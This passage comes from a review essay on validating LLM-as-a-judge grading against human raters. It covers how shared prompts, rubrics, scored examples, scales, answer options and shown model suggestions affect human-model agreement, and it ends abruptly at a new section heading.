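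Li and colleagues concluded that typos and reversed labels affected people less than models, but people were still affected. Reversing the labels significantly changed their offensiveness ratings. Shuffling the 13 emotion labels did not significantly change their answers, but misspelling most of them did ("fear" became "feer" and "trust" became "turst"). Across both tasks, two of the eight neutral changes and six of the ten sensitive changes had a significant effect on people. A significant effect means only that people answered differently, and their answers could have moved closer to a model's or further away.

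### Same prompt against different prompts

Li and colleagues also directly measured the distance between people's answers and models' answers. For each model and task, they compared the model's answers under each of the ten prompts with people's answers under each of the same prompts, which gives 100 distances. In ten of these comparisons, the people and the model had the same prompt. The researchers reported that people and models were closer when their prompts were identical, and recommended using consistent prompts for both.

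The published distances do show a gain, but a very small one. These are the averages over the five models:

| Task | Same prompt | Different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 0.564 | 0.569 |
| Emotion | 0.500 | 0.507 |

Every prompt counts equally in both columns, so a prompt that confuses people or models can't create the gap. Noise in the human answers inflates both columns, so the gain is a somewhat larger share of the true distance than of the measured distance. Li and colleagues reported no significance test for the gain.

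The choice of model mattered more than sharing a prompt. With the same set of prompts for offensiveness, the average distance from people was 0.52 for Falcon3-7B and 0.61 for Mistral-7B, a difference about 20 times as large as the gain from sharing. Asking models to explain their answers also helped more than sharing a prompt. On the emotion task, models that had to give a reason were 0.468 from people on average, whatever prompt the people had read, compared with 0.506 across all the models' prompts.

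On the offensiveness task, almost all of the gain from sharing prompts came from two of them, the seven-point scale and the definitions. The definitions are the closest thing in the study to a rubric, since they explain each label in a sentence. When the models had the definitions, people who had also read them rated more like the models, which is the effect that would worry someone validating an AI judge. Those people's ratings were 0.554 away from the models', compared with an average of 0.576 for people who had read one of the other nine prompts.

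However, people who had read the definitions were just as close to models that had *not* read them (0.551). The definitions may have moved people toward the models because they describe offensiveness much as models already judge it, but the difference could also be chance. On the emotion task, people who saw the labels in capitals were also closer than average to the models, by a similar amount, even though capitals didn't significantly change people's answers. A difference of this size between groups of ten people is therefore weak evidence of an effect.

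I would not extend the result to a long rubric, and the reasons are specific to the study.

Most of the prompts in Li and colleagues' study were a single sentence, and Röttger and colleagues found that a short definition did not improve agreement among people, while detailed guidelines improved it greatly. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that some raters may have stopped reading the prompt once they knew the task. Both tasks were subjective, and the models were small compared with today's AI judges. Within those limits, the study is evidence against the idea that reading the same prompt as a model is enough to make people grade more like it.

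### Rewording a judge's prompt without changing its meaning

Copying a judge's prompt gives raters its content and its wording. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) changed only the wording, by having a model paraphrase prompts for AI judges four times each. For example, the question was whether a chatbot's response was "understandable" in one version and "clear and easy to comprehend" in another. Human reviewers found that the versions mostly described the same task, giving them an average score of 76 out of 100.

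Ten experienced freelancers then graded 650 items using these prompts, with at least three people per item. Across the different wordings, their grades had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.80, an average pairwise Cohen's kappa of 0.71, and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63. AI judges were less consistent than the freelancers across wordings. A judge's Fleiss' kappa with itself averaged 0.40 when the wording changed, compared with 0.89 when it received the same prompt repeatedly.

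People therefore seem to respond mainly to what a prompt asks for. A faithful paraphrase of the judge's prompt would probably get about the same grades from people, so copying it word for word would neither help nor hurt much.

Rewording also had little effect on how well the judges matched people overall. On three data sets with existing human scores, the best wording improved the judge's correlation with those scores by at most 0.02 over the default. Individual grades changed a good deal, but the changes largely canceled out, so checking only the overall correlation could miss them.

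### Misleading instructions

Giving people and models the same prompt can also make their answers differ more, if the people follow it and the models don't. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) showed this with deliberately bad instructions in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* Earlier work had found that models performed surprisingly well with irrelevant or misleading prompts. Some researchers took this as a sign that models don't use instructions as people do, but they had assumed, without testing, that people would perform badly with such prompts.

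The underlying task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one statement follows from another. Webson and colleagues wrote 22 prompts of four kinds:

| Kind of prompt | What came with the two statements |
|---|---|
| Instructive | A question about whether the second follows from the first |
| Misleading | A question about something else, such as grammar or shared words |
| Irrelevant | An unrelated remark, for example about city zoning |
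| Empty | Nothing |

For the misleading prompts, the researchers chose statements for which the two tasks had opposite answers, so a person's answer shows which task they did. One passage explained that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female rabbit a doe, and was followed by the statement that a female rabbit is called a buck. A person asked whether the passage and statement share many similar words should answer yes, while a person judging whether the statement follows from the passage should answer no.

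The study collected responses from 597 crowd workers and kept 504 after removing those who finished implausibly fast. Only each person's first answer counted, so practice could not affect the results. T0++, Flan-T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received the same items.

People usually did what the misleading prompts asked. T0++ and Flan-T5 tended to judge whether the second statement followed from the first, as if they had received the normal instructions, and GPT-3.5 did so to a lesser extent. When the prompt asked whether two statements had the same meaning, people answered that question and so scored 0 on the original task, while T0++ scored 1 and Flan-T5 scored 0.6. GPT-4 behaved more like people overall, but it also scored 1 on this prompt.

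The people's low scores did not reflect poor ability. Everyone also answered control questions, and those who got a perfect score on the misleading tasks in the controls were the most likely to follow the misleading prompt on the first item, giving answers that were correct for what the prompt asked.

When the prompt was irrelevant, by contrast, people and models both tended to guess the original task. After a complaint about the grammar of Middle English, people scored 0.79 and the four models scored between 0.67 and 0.83. The prompt hadn't told them what to do, so similar answers don't prove that either people or models were following the instructions.

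A small pilot with students suggests that feedback can override a written instruction. One student was told to judge whether statements were paraphrases, but the feedback marked answers according to the original task. The student soon worked out the original task and switched to it. Another, whose prompt asked about grammar, remained confused. Like this feedback, scored examples show raters how a grader actually behaves.

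The misleading prompts suggest an advantage of sharing instructions with raters when validating an AI judge. Suppose a rubric tells graders to ignore the length of an answer, but the judge keeps rewarding long answers. Raters who follow the rubric will disagree with the judge, which will expose the fault. Raters without the rubric might also favor long answers, making the judge look better than it is.

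The models in that study are now old, and newer ones follow ordinary instructions more like people do. Nakamura and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on the 14 political science tasks, and found that every model except Mistral 7B agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. On the seven tasks where people agreed most, the average alpha was 0.61 among people and between 0.47 and 0.64 for those models. But these codebooks were sensible, so the result doesn't show what the newer models would do with misleading ones.

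### Testing for shared errors

Wording experiments can show that instructions changed people's answers, and crossed comparisons can show whether the change brought people closer to a model. Measuring whether people became more accurate also requires a reference standard, which the offensiveness and political science tasks lacked. Webson and colleagues had correct answers, but their misleading prompts changed which question people were answering, so a lower score didn't mean people made more mistakes.

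A direct test for shared errors would need a rubric with a known fault and items whose correct grades come from another source. For example, a rubric for medical answers might wrongly list a safe drug combination as dangerous. Half of the raters and one copy of the judge would receive the faulty rubric, and the other half and a second copy would receive a corrected one. If raters with the faulty rubric failed the same safe answers as the judge that used it, and raters with the corrected rubric passed them, the rubric would have caused the shared error. Researchers could use the unaffected items to check whether the rubric otherwise helped people grade correctly, and would have to weigh that benefit against the shared error.

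## Experiments that change the answer options, the scale or the scored examples

The parts of a rater's instructions that list the labels, set the scale or show graded sample answers also matter, even though they state no criterion for a good answer. Li, Papay and Klinger found that new labels and a new scale changed people's ratings. In older research on image classifiers, changing only the wrong answers people could choose from lowered their agreement with a machine from 50% to 28.5%.

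### Scored examples

Three scored examples made two language models better at rating originality but hardly helped people. In *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?*, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025) used students' solutions to open-ended design problems. At least three raters trained in engineering had already scored each solution's originality from 1 to 5, and the researchers combined those scores into a reference score. They recruited 80 people with degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and kept 72 after quality checks.

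Thirty-five of the 72 rated solutions without seeing any examples. The other 37 first saw three other solutions to the same problem, which the engineers had scored 1, 3 and 5. The researchers chose this spread to avoid pulling people toward one end of the scale. After rating a solution's originality, each person explained the rating in a sentence or two and then rated the solution's cleverness (is it insightful or witty?), remoteness (is it far from everyday ideas?) and uncommonness (would few people think of it?). Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini did the same task with similar instructions and the same examples.

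| Correlation with the engineers' originality scores | Without examples | With three examples |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| The two models | 0.60 and 0.67 | 0.74 and 0.76 |

The models' gains in correlation were statistically significant, but the people's gain was not. Correlation doesn't measure how high or low the scores are overall, so the gains don't show that the models gave the same scores as the engineers. GPT-4o mini gave most solutions a 2 and rarely gave a 5.

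The examples may have changed what people paid attention to. People who saw them gave originality ratings that followed remoteness less closely. Their ratings also followed uncommonness less closely and cleverness more closely, but those two changes were small enough to be chance, so the statistics don't establish that people shifted toward cleverness. Laverghetta and colleagues suggest that people without examples had to compare each solution with others they recalled, which made them think about how unusual it was. Consistent with this, people who had seen examples made fewer comparisons in their written explanations.

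With examples, the models' ratings of all three other qualities became more closely correlated with their originality ratings, with correlations as high as 0.99. If a judge's cleverness and originality scores correlate at 0.99, they carry nearly the same information. People distinguished the qualities more, and the correlations among their four ratings stayed between 0.45 and 0.67 with or without examples. A developer who validated only the originality score would see a more accurate judge and could miss that its other three scores now added very little information.

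Laverghetta and colleagues did not report how closely people's ratings matched the models', so we can't tell from their results whether the examples brought the two closer. If we assume that people's departures from the engineers' scores are unrelated to the models', we can roughly estimate the correlation between people and a model by multiplying their correlations with the engineers. That gives 0.26 to 0.29 without examples (0.44 × 0.60 and 0.44 × 0.67) and 0.35 to 0.36 with them. Most of the rise comes from the models' scores getting closer to the engineers'. But the estimate depends heavily on the assumption, because the published figures with examples would allow a correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.9. People and models became less alike in how they related remoteness to originality.

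The examples in this experiment came with the engineers' scores, which were also the reference standard, so learning from them should make a grader more accurate. Examples in an AI judge's prompt may instead be scored by one developer, and a rater who learned from those could move toward the developer's taste without becoming more accurate. The study did not test this or vary which examples people saw or their order.

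### Examples as patterns to copy

The evidence is clearer that people follow examples when they write. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 data sets, mostly of questions that crowd workers had written to test language models. The workers' instructions included sample questions. For each data set, the researchers identified the most common word pattern in the samples. On average, the pattern appeared in 73% of the samples and about 60% of what the workers wrote. In one set of questions about the duration of events, "how long" appeared in all three samples and in 88% of the workers' questions.

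Some of this would happen anyway, because "how long" is a natural way to ask about duration. To check, Parmar and colleagues had ten graduate students write questions for two of the data sets, with and without samples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the duration questions written with samples and 38% of those written without. For the other data set, whose samples often asked for someone's name, the figures were 32% and 8%. The test was tiny, but it suggests that both the samples and the task itself contributed to the pattern.

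The copied patterns also made models look better than they were, because a model could do well by learning a pattern that appeared in both the training and test questions. The smaller version of T5, a language model, scored about 7% lower on test questions without the pattern than on those with it, and the larger version scored about 3% lower.

These people were writing questions, not grading answers, and a rater who picks a number from 1 to 5 has no phrase to copy. But scored examples could mislead raters in a similar way. If every top-scoring example happens to be long, raters might conclude that length earns a high score, and a judge given the same examples might make the same error. Parmar and colleagues did not test this, but their results make it plausible.

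### The grading scale

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether people and AI judges agree more on some scales than on others. Twelve graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o and Mistral 7B, scored 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The students scored a given benchmark on different scales in separate sessions, usually at least a week apart. All three scales allowed fractions, so 3.5 out of 5 could express the same opinion as 7 out of 10. The students received the same prompts as the models, without the opening line that told each model it was an expert.

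The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which lowers a grader's score for being consistently too generous or too strict. For two graders and n items, the formula is:

ICC = (I − E) / (I + E + (2/n)(G − E))

I, G and E are mean squares from an analysis of variance. I measures how much the items' average grades differ from one another, G measures how much the two graders' averages differ, and E measures the remaining variation. In the earlier example of three essays, the rater gave 1, 2 and 4 and the judge gave 3, 4 and 5, so Kendall's tau was 1. For the same grades, I is 3.17, G is 4.17 and E is 0.17, so the ICC is 3.00 / (3.33 + 2.67) = 0.50. The ICC is below 1 mostly because the judge gave higher grades than the rater.

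Li, Zhao and colleagues compared people with models by averaging the twelve students' scores and the six models' scores for each item, then calculating the ICC between the two sets of averages. The last column gives the average gap between them as a share of the 0–5 scale's range.

| Benchmark and task | Type | ICC, 0–5 | ICC, 0–10 | ICC, 0–100 | Average gap, 0–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B: are two sentences similar? | Mostly objective | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 10.2% |
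| ToxiGen: is a text toxic? | Mostly objective | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 13.0% |
| MoralChoice: is a decision ethical? | Mixed | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 9.5% |
| TruthfulQA: is an answer true? | Mixed | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 15.7% |
| SummEval: is a summary good? | Subjective | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 10.0% |
| MT-Bench: is a chatbot's answer good? | Subjective | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 8.5% |
| All 150 items | | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 11.1% |

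Agreement between students and models depended far more on the type of task than on the scale. They had the same criteria throughout, but their ICC on the 0–5 scale ranged from 0.52 for chatbot answers to 0.91 for sentence similarity. Sharing a prompt therefore doesn't guarantee close agreement. We can't tell from this study how much sharing helped, because no group of students graded without the judges' prompts.

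The ICC on MT-Bench was low even though the average gap between people's and models' scores was the smallest of the six, smaller even than on STS-B. The ICC measures disagreement relative to how much the items differ. If nearly all the answers are fairly good, even a small disagreement can change which ones look best, and the ICC will be low. The overall figure of 0.85 hides the weak agreement on individual tasks because it pools sentences, summaries and moral decisions whose scores vary widely.

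Li, Zhao and colleagues concluded that a 0–5 scale produces the closest agreement between people and model judges, but the evidence is thin. The 0–100 scale did almost as well overall, and another scale beat 0–5 on two of the six benchmarks, though each benchmark contributed only 25 items. Much of the drop in agreement on the 0–10 scale came from the six male students. Their ICC with the models fell from 0.84 on the 0–5 scale to 0.75 on the 0–10 scale, while the six women's fell only from 0.83 to 0.81. The men also agreed less with one another on the 0–10 scale, which could mean that a few of them graded carelessly.

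Chance variation in a model's answers could also have affected the ranking. When the researchers changed only the setting that controls randomness, Llama's ICC with people on the 0–10 scale ranged from 0.69 to 0.75. That spread is larger than the overall difference between the best and worst scales. The choice of judge made an even bigger difference. On the 0–5 scale, GPT-4o reached 0.82 and Mistral 7B reached 0.60.

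A new scale can also change which answers a judge rates higher. After the researchers converted all scores to a common range, each model's sentence-similarity scores stayed nearly the same across the three scales, with ICCs above 0.9. But on MT-Bench, Mistral's ICC across the scales was only 0.48, compared with 0.87 for Llama. Part of this variation is random, because the models ran at a setting that makes their scores vary even when the scale stays the same.

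People and judges always used the same scale in this study, so it doesn't show what happens when their scales differ. A task design that works well for people also may not suit the judge. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) found that the effects of task design on people did not predict its effects on seven language models, and that the same change could have opposite effects on different models.

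Task layout can also matter. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), some people answered every question about a tweet on one screen, while others labeled 50 tweets and then saw the same 50 again. Models trained on the second group's labels did relatively poorly, and the researchers tentatively blamed fatigue.

### The answer options

The most direct experiments on answer options predate AI judges. They used abstract patterns that image classifiers confidently mistake for familiar objects, like the one in Firestone's crossword-puzzle example. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed 48 such patterns to people online, explained that a machine had labeled them, and asked people to guess the machine's label. When people chose between the machine's label and a label drawn at random from the other patterns, they picked the machine's label 74% of the time.

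Zhou and Firestone then made the task harder by listing all 48 labels at once. They reported that 88% of people still agreed with the machine more often than chance. Replying in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) pointed out that this figure counts a person as agreeing with the machine even if they matched it on only two of the 48 patterns. By the same method, a group of blindfolded people would show about 45% agreement. When Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results as average agreement, people matched the machine on only 10% of the patterns.

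They also ran a new experiment with ten of the patterns and 200 people, changing only the wrong answers. Half of the people saw the machine's label beside three random ones, and the other half saw it beside three labels for objects that shared some visible feature with the pattern. For a glowing orange curve that the machine called a volcano, these similar-looking alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp.

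The last column of this table corrects for chance as kappa does, taking chance agreement as one divided by the number of options.

| Options shown to people | Agreement with the machine | Chance | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Zhou and Firestone, 48 patterns* | | | |
| Machine's label and one random label | 74.2% | 50% | 0.48 |
| Machine's first and second choices | 61.6% | 50% | 0.23 |
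| All 48 labels, "think like a machine" | 10.1% | 2.1% | 0.08 |
| All 48 labels, "What is this?" | 10.0% | 2.1% | 0.08 |
| *Dujmović and colleagues, ten patterns* | | | |
| Machine's label and three random labels | 49.8% | 25% | 0.33 |
| Machine's label and three similar-looking ones | 28.5% | 25% | 0.05 |

Correcting for chance does not remove the effect of which answer options people are given. Dujmović and colleagues explain the results as educated guessing. People could see that a pattern was orange and curved, which let them reject "computer keyboard" but not choose between a volcano and a table lamp. The machine assigned its label more than 99% confidence with 1,000 categories available.

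Both sets of wrong answers affected how hard the task was. Random labels are often easy to rule out, and Dujmović and colleagues picked the similar-looking ones by eye to make the task hard. Zhou and Firestone had anticipated part of the objection by testing the machine's second choice. They also conceded that people probably couldn't identify the patterns without seeing the labels, but noted that the machine had to choose from a fixed list too.

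Changing the task framing made no difference in this case. One group had to "think like a machine" and another had to say what each picture was, and both matched the machine on about 10% of the patterns. These classifiers were of a much older kind than today's AI judges, so the percentages don't apply to those judges, but the guessing strategy could. For example, if raters and a judge must label the main fault in an answer as "rude", "off topic" or "inaccurate", they will agree on a polite answer that is on topic, because only "inaccurate" is left. If the list also included "misleading" and "out of date", they might often disagree.

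A short list can also force graders to pick one answer when they consider several reasonable. Suppose a rater and a judge label 100 comments as toxic or not toxic, and both think the same 30 could reasonably go either way. If the rater calls those 30 "not toxic" and the judge calls them "toxic", they agree on at most 70 comments, but they can agree on all 100 if both choose "toxic". A rule for doubtful cases, like the earlier "when in doubt, pass", could raise agreement by 30 percentage points without changing either grader's opinion of the comments.

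In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) prove that single answers can't show how many graders found more than one answer reasonable, unless the instructions specify how to record such cases. Possible remedies are to add a "maybe" option for items where both "yes" and "no" are reasonable, or to let graders mark every answer they consider reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and eight models, judges chosen by their agreement with graders' single answers sometimes performed 30% worse than judges chosen using every answer graders marked as reasonable.

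The 30% figure comes from a toxicity task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small second to last when only single answers counted, but Mistral Small ranked first when every reasonable answer counted. The original raters were never asked for all the answers they found reasonable, so the researchers had to make an assumption. In one version of the analysis, they varied the assumed share of "not toxic or hard to say" responses that came from people who would also have accepted "toxic". Claude remained the better judge at shares of 20% or less, and Mistral Small overtook it at 30%.

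## Experiments that show raters the model's answers

Seeing a model's answers changes people's labels much more than reading its codebook does. In the largest experiment here, most raters with GPT-4's codebook chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had chosen. When raters also saw GPT-4's labels, that figure rose above 80%. The effect looks smaller in studies where raters commit to a grade before they see the model's.

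### Anchoring

Researchers usually explain this effect as anchoring, in which a value seen beforehand pulls a later judgment toward it. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Tversky and Kahneman first spun a wheel of fortune to get a number between 0 and 100, and each person said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number before estimating it. The median estimate was 25 among people whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45 among those whose wheel stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

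Tversky and Kahneman attribute anchoring to people starting from the first value and adjusting too little. People can also produce the anchor themselves. High school students had five seconds to estimate either 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 or the same product written from 1 up to 8. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, and the correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated, so starting with the large numbers led to larger estimates.

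Other psychologists think an anchor works by bringing to mind evidence that supports it. A rater who sees "Score: 3" beside an answer may look for reasons it deserves a 3 and find some.

An AI judge's score is usually informative, unlike the number on the wheel, which had no bearing on the question about Africa. A rater who moves toward the score might be anchored by it, learning from a competent grader, or saving effort. Most experiments with suggestions can't separate these causes. Any of the three is a problem in a validation, because the rater's grade is no longer independent of the judge's.

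### Anchors in instructions that contain no answer

Tversky and Kahneman wrote that the starting value can come from how a problem is formulated or from a partial computation. Grading instructions could supply either. The instruction "Start at 5 and take off a point for each fault" gives every rater the same high starting value, and raters who adjust too little will grade generously. A long checklist could have a similar effect if its first few criteria are easy to meet, because a rater may form a good impression early and revise it too little. Scored examples also show raters specific grades.

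Instructions can also lead raters to look for particular evidence. A rubric that mentions missing safety warnings will make raters check for missing warnings, even though it contains no information about whether the answer being graded lacks one.

Raters who see the model's answer can defer to it, or copy it to save effort. General instructions don't contain an answer, so they should have fewer ways to influence raters. They would also bring raters closer to the model only if the model reacted to them in the same way. If people grade generously after reading "start at 5" and the model doesn't, the shared instruction will move their grades further apart. This is an extrapolation from experiments on numerical estimates, not grading.

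### A large experiment with crowd workers

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran an experiment with 410 raters and more than 7,000 completed annotations, after registering their plan in advance. The main task used 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about the COVID-19 pandemic. Raters decided which of 20 labels applied to each quote, such as "employers" for a speaker who mentioned work as a factor in a health decision. Five people labeled each quote in each of four conditions:

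- **Control:** raters saw no suggestions.
- **Text:** the words "Suggested tags" and GPT-4's labels appeared below the quote.
- **Text with disclosure:** the same list appeared as "Suggested tags from AI".
- **Highlighting:** GPT-4's labels were already highlighted among the answer options.

The researchers kept a label if at least three of the five raters chose it. For each quote, they calculated the share of GPT-4's labels that were among those kept, and then averaged these shares. They repeated the calculation with stricter majorities and ran the text condition again with labels from another model, Llama 3.1 70B.

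| Raters who had to choose a label | Control, compared with GPT-4 | GPT-4's labels shown, three formats | Llama's labels shown, compared with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% | 65% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% | 53% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% | 30% |

Telling raters that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. Overlap was above 80% in all three formats, and raters found the suggestions about equally helpful in each. Highlighting increased unanimity the most, with all five raters accepting 38% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 8% in the control group.

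Schroeder and colleagues then tested what would happen if a developer used these human labels to measure GPT-4's performance. They used the F1 score, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of the model's labels that match the human labels, and recall is the share of the human labels that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If GPT-4 applies "employers" to ten quotes, the human majority applies it to eight, and six of those quotes are the same, then precision is 0.60, recall is 0.75, and F1 is 0.67. An F1 of 1 would mean the two sets of labels were identical.

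GPT-4's F1 score, averaged over the labels, was 0.47 against the control group's answers and 0.79 against the answers of raters who had seen its suggestions as text. GPT-4's answers were the same in both calculations, so the entire gain came from differences in the raters' answers. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. For the label about trust in community organizations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

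The suggestions would also have changed the conclusions of someone studying the conversations. In the control group, the majority found four quotes in which a speaker based a health decision on data. With GPT-4's suggestions, the majority found 19, which would have made this motive seem common rather than rare.

The study had no reference standard, so it can't show whether the new labels were better or worse. Each rater also answered two test questions, and about 12% of these answers were wrong, with no significant difference between conditions. But the researchers had chosen test passages on which nearly all earlier raters agreed, so the test could catch people who weren't paying attention, but not people who accepted a plausible wrong label on a hard quote. Raters who saw GPT-4's suggestions felt more confident, but they took 66 to 79 seconds per quote, compared with 54 without them. Part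 of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

### What the control group had in common with GPT-4

The control group helps show the effect of shared instructions because its raters used the same codebook as GPT-4. Before starting, they had to spend at least three minutes on a training document about the codebook. During the task, they could open the full codebook or point at a label to see its definition. GPT-4's prompt contained the labels and their definitions. Even so, the majority chose only 40% of the labels GPT-4 chose.

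The rest of the text differed. GPT-4 was asked for "a comprehensive set of thematic labels" and an answer in a computer-readable format. Raters learned that the conversations were meant to reveal which resources had helped people in the pandemic and how people made health decisions. They then answered seven questions, such as which outside influences the speaker mentioned, and checked every label that applied. Both GPT-4 and the raters could answer that no label applied or that the quote was too ambiguous. The raters and GPT-4 therefore had the same rubric and nearly the same answer options, but different task framing.

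A model asked to be comprehensive may apply more labels than people do, which would lower the overlap. The majority rule also lowers it by discarding any label that only one or two raters chose. The same control group's overlap falls from 40% to 8% when the rule requires five raters to choose a label instead of three. The 40% therefore doesn't measure how often a typical rater agreed with GPT-4.

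The experiment also can't measure how much the codebook contributed, because every group had it. People given only the names of the labels might have matched 30% of GPT-4's choices, or 40%. But the results do show that a shared codebook is not enough to make people label like the model, because adding the model's answers raised overlap by more than 40 percentage points among people who already had its codebook.

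### Policy experts with and without suggestions

The same contrast appears in a much smaller study, *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), in which four policy experts analyzed interviews about India's AI policy. The experts first drew up a list of 20 topics. Then they and GPT-4 each used the list to assign topics to every paragraph of new interviews. Each expert labeled one interview without suggestions and another with GPT-4's labels already marked in the text. Every interview was labeled once each way.

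| Expert | Kappa with GPT-4, no suggestions | Kappa with GPT-4, suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Average | 0.44 | 0.72 |

Choi and colleagues concluded that the suggestions had anchored the experts. All four figures rose, but it is uncertain by how much. Half of the average gain came from the fourth expert, who was interrupted so often that the researchers excluded them from the speed measurements. Without this expert, the average gain falls from 0.28 to 0.18. The tiny reported p-value comes from treating 176 paragraphs as separate observations, even though only four people took part.

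The three experts whose speed was measured also worked faster with suggestions, going from 96 words a minute to 225. The third expert worked almost four times as fast, yet agreed with GPT-4 only slightly more. Speed and agreement with the model therefore don't have to rise together, though a single expert's figures can't show much because interviews differ in difficulty.

### Raters who decide first

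In some studies, raters record their own grade before they see the model's. In the MT-Bench study, raters who had disagreed with GPT-4 then saw its reasons and verdict, and they were willing to change their vote in 34% of those cases.

This procedure can only increase agreement, because raters who already agreed with GPT-4 never saw an argument for the other side. If everyone who was willing to change had adopted GPT-4's verdict, agreement would have risen from 66% to about 78%, counting ties. Some of those changes could have been improvements, since raters can easily check a reason such as "these headlines ignore the ethical dilemmas the user asked about", but we can't tell how many without correct answers to compare against.

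Experts in a more recent study changed relatively few of their grades after seeing an AI judge's scores. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) had 12 people with teaching experience grade 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. In a second round, they saw the judge's score and reasons for each grade, rated how far they agreed with it, and could revise their own grade. The instructions warned them that the judge could be wrong and told them to verify its scores instead of copying them.

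The researchers also replaced some of the judge's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the original, without telling the experts. This tests blind acceptance better than most studies do, because a rater who simply follows the judge will accept the wrong scores too. The analysis used 26 of these altered scores.

Experts revised 17% of their grades where the judge was roughly right and 21% where an error had been planted. When the judge was right, nearly all of the revisions were improvements. Only 17% of the revisions made after a planted error moved toward the wrong score and away from the correct one. The experts had usually noticed that something was off. On a five-point scale, their average agreement with the judge was 3.85 when it was right and 2.73 for the planted errors. They still missed many of these errors and clearly rejected only 44%.

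Agreement among the experts also rose, from a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38 to 0.50. Dong and colleagues caution that nobody graded the videos a second time without the judge's help, so practice may explain part of the increase.

People were similarly reluctant to change their labels in *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026). Eighteen people marked about 29 social media posts each as relevant or irrelevant to a topic they had picked. They then wrote a prompt asking a model to do the same and looked at its labels. On average, they changed only 16% of the labels that the model disagreed with.

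That could mean people resist suggestions once they have decided, but these suggestions were also poor. After the revisions, people's labels still differed from the model's on 52% of posts, about what a coin flip would produce. Most participants had used the default model, GPT-3.5, which was years old by then. The result also bears on shared instructions, because the model didn't label as the rater did even though the rater had written its prompt, usually by filling in a template.

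Raters in these three studies kept most of their original grades, whereas the crowd workers who saw suggestions from the start accepted most of the suggestions. Grading first probably helps raters keep their own judgment, and the annotation project *WhoSaidIt* (2026) hides model output until people have made a first judgment for this reason. But the studies also differ in the raters' expertise, the quality of the suggestions and the warnings people received. None of them directly compared grading before seeing suggestions with grading after.

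### Whether suggestions make people more accurate

Seeing the model's suggestions can make raters agree with it more because the model is right. One teaching video in the *EduPanel* study placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation at first, but the AI judge caught the mistake. An expert who lowered the video's accuracy score after reading the judge's comment would agree more with the judge and also grade more accurately.

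Leaving out the items with planted errors, the experts' mean error against the reference grades fell from 0.87 points to 0.73. But one researcher had set the reference grades after reading the judge's comments, so the judge had influenced them. The experts' combined grades from the first round were free of that influence, and measured against those, the error fell from 0.78 to 0.68. In the DNA case, however, the correction would count as an error under this second measure.

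Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) studied how the choice of reference labels affects such results in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*. Fifty-one high school students labeled 50 knee X-rays as showing arthritis or not, once alone and once with an image classifier, at least four weeks apart. With the classifier, they gave their own diagnosis first and could change it after seeing the classifier's. The X-rays came from a public repository, and the classifier was trained on that repository's labels. If those labels contain a systematic mistake, the classifier will tend to repeat it, and a student who accepts the mistake will be scored as correct against those labels.

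The students' accuracy, measured against the repository's labels, rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the classifier's help. The researchers then had a radiologist and two trainee radiologists grade the 50 X-rays without seeing the labels or the classifier's output. This panel judged 23 of them borderline. On the other 27, the students' accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be chance.

Some of the apparent benefit may therefore have come from errors that the classifier and the repository shared, but the evidence for this is weaker than those percentages suggest. The odds of a correct diagnosis rose by 23% on the first measure and 16% on the second, which is not a large difference, and an effect is harder to detect with 27 images than with 50. The panel was also an imperfect reference, because its members agreed only modestly before discussion on which knees had arthritis (Fleiss'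 kappa of 0.38).

How much people gain or lose from suggestions also depends on their attitudes toward AI. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI had filled in for tables of emissions data. Those who viewed AI favorably left more of its errors uncorrected, while those who viewed it less favorably changed more labels that were already right but were more accurate overall. The task was objective, so suggestions can influence more than matters of taste. The AI's accuracy on the first three tables didn't affect how people treated the next seven, which suggests they didn't adjust their trust to its performance.

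### Rubrics written by the model

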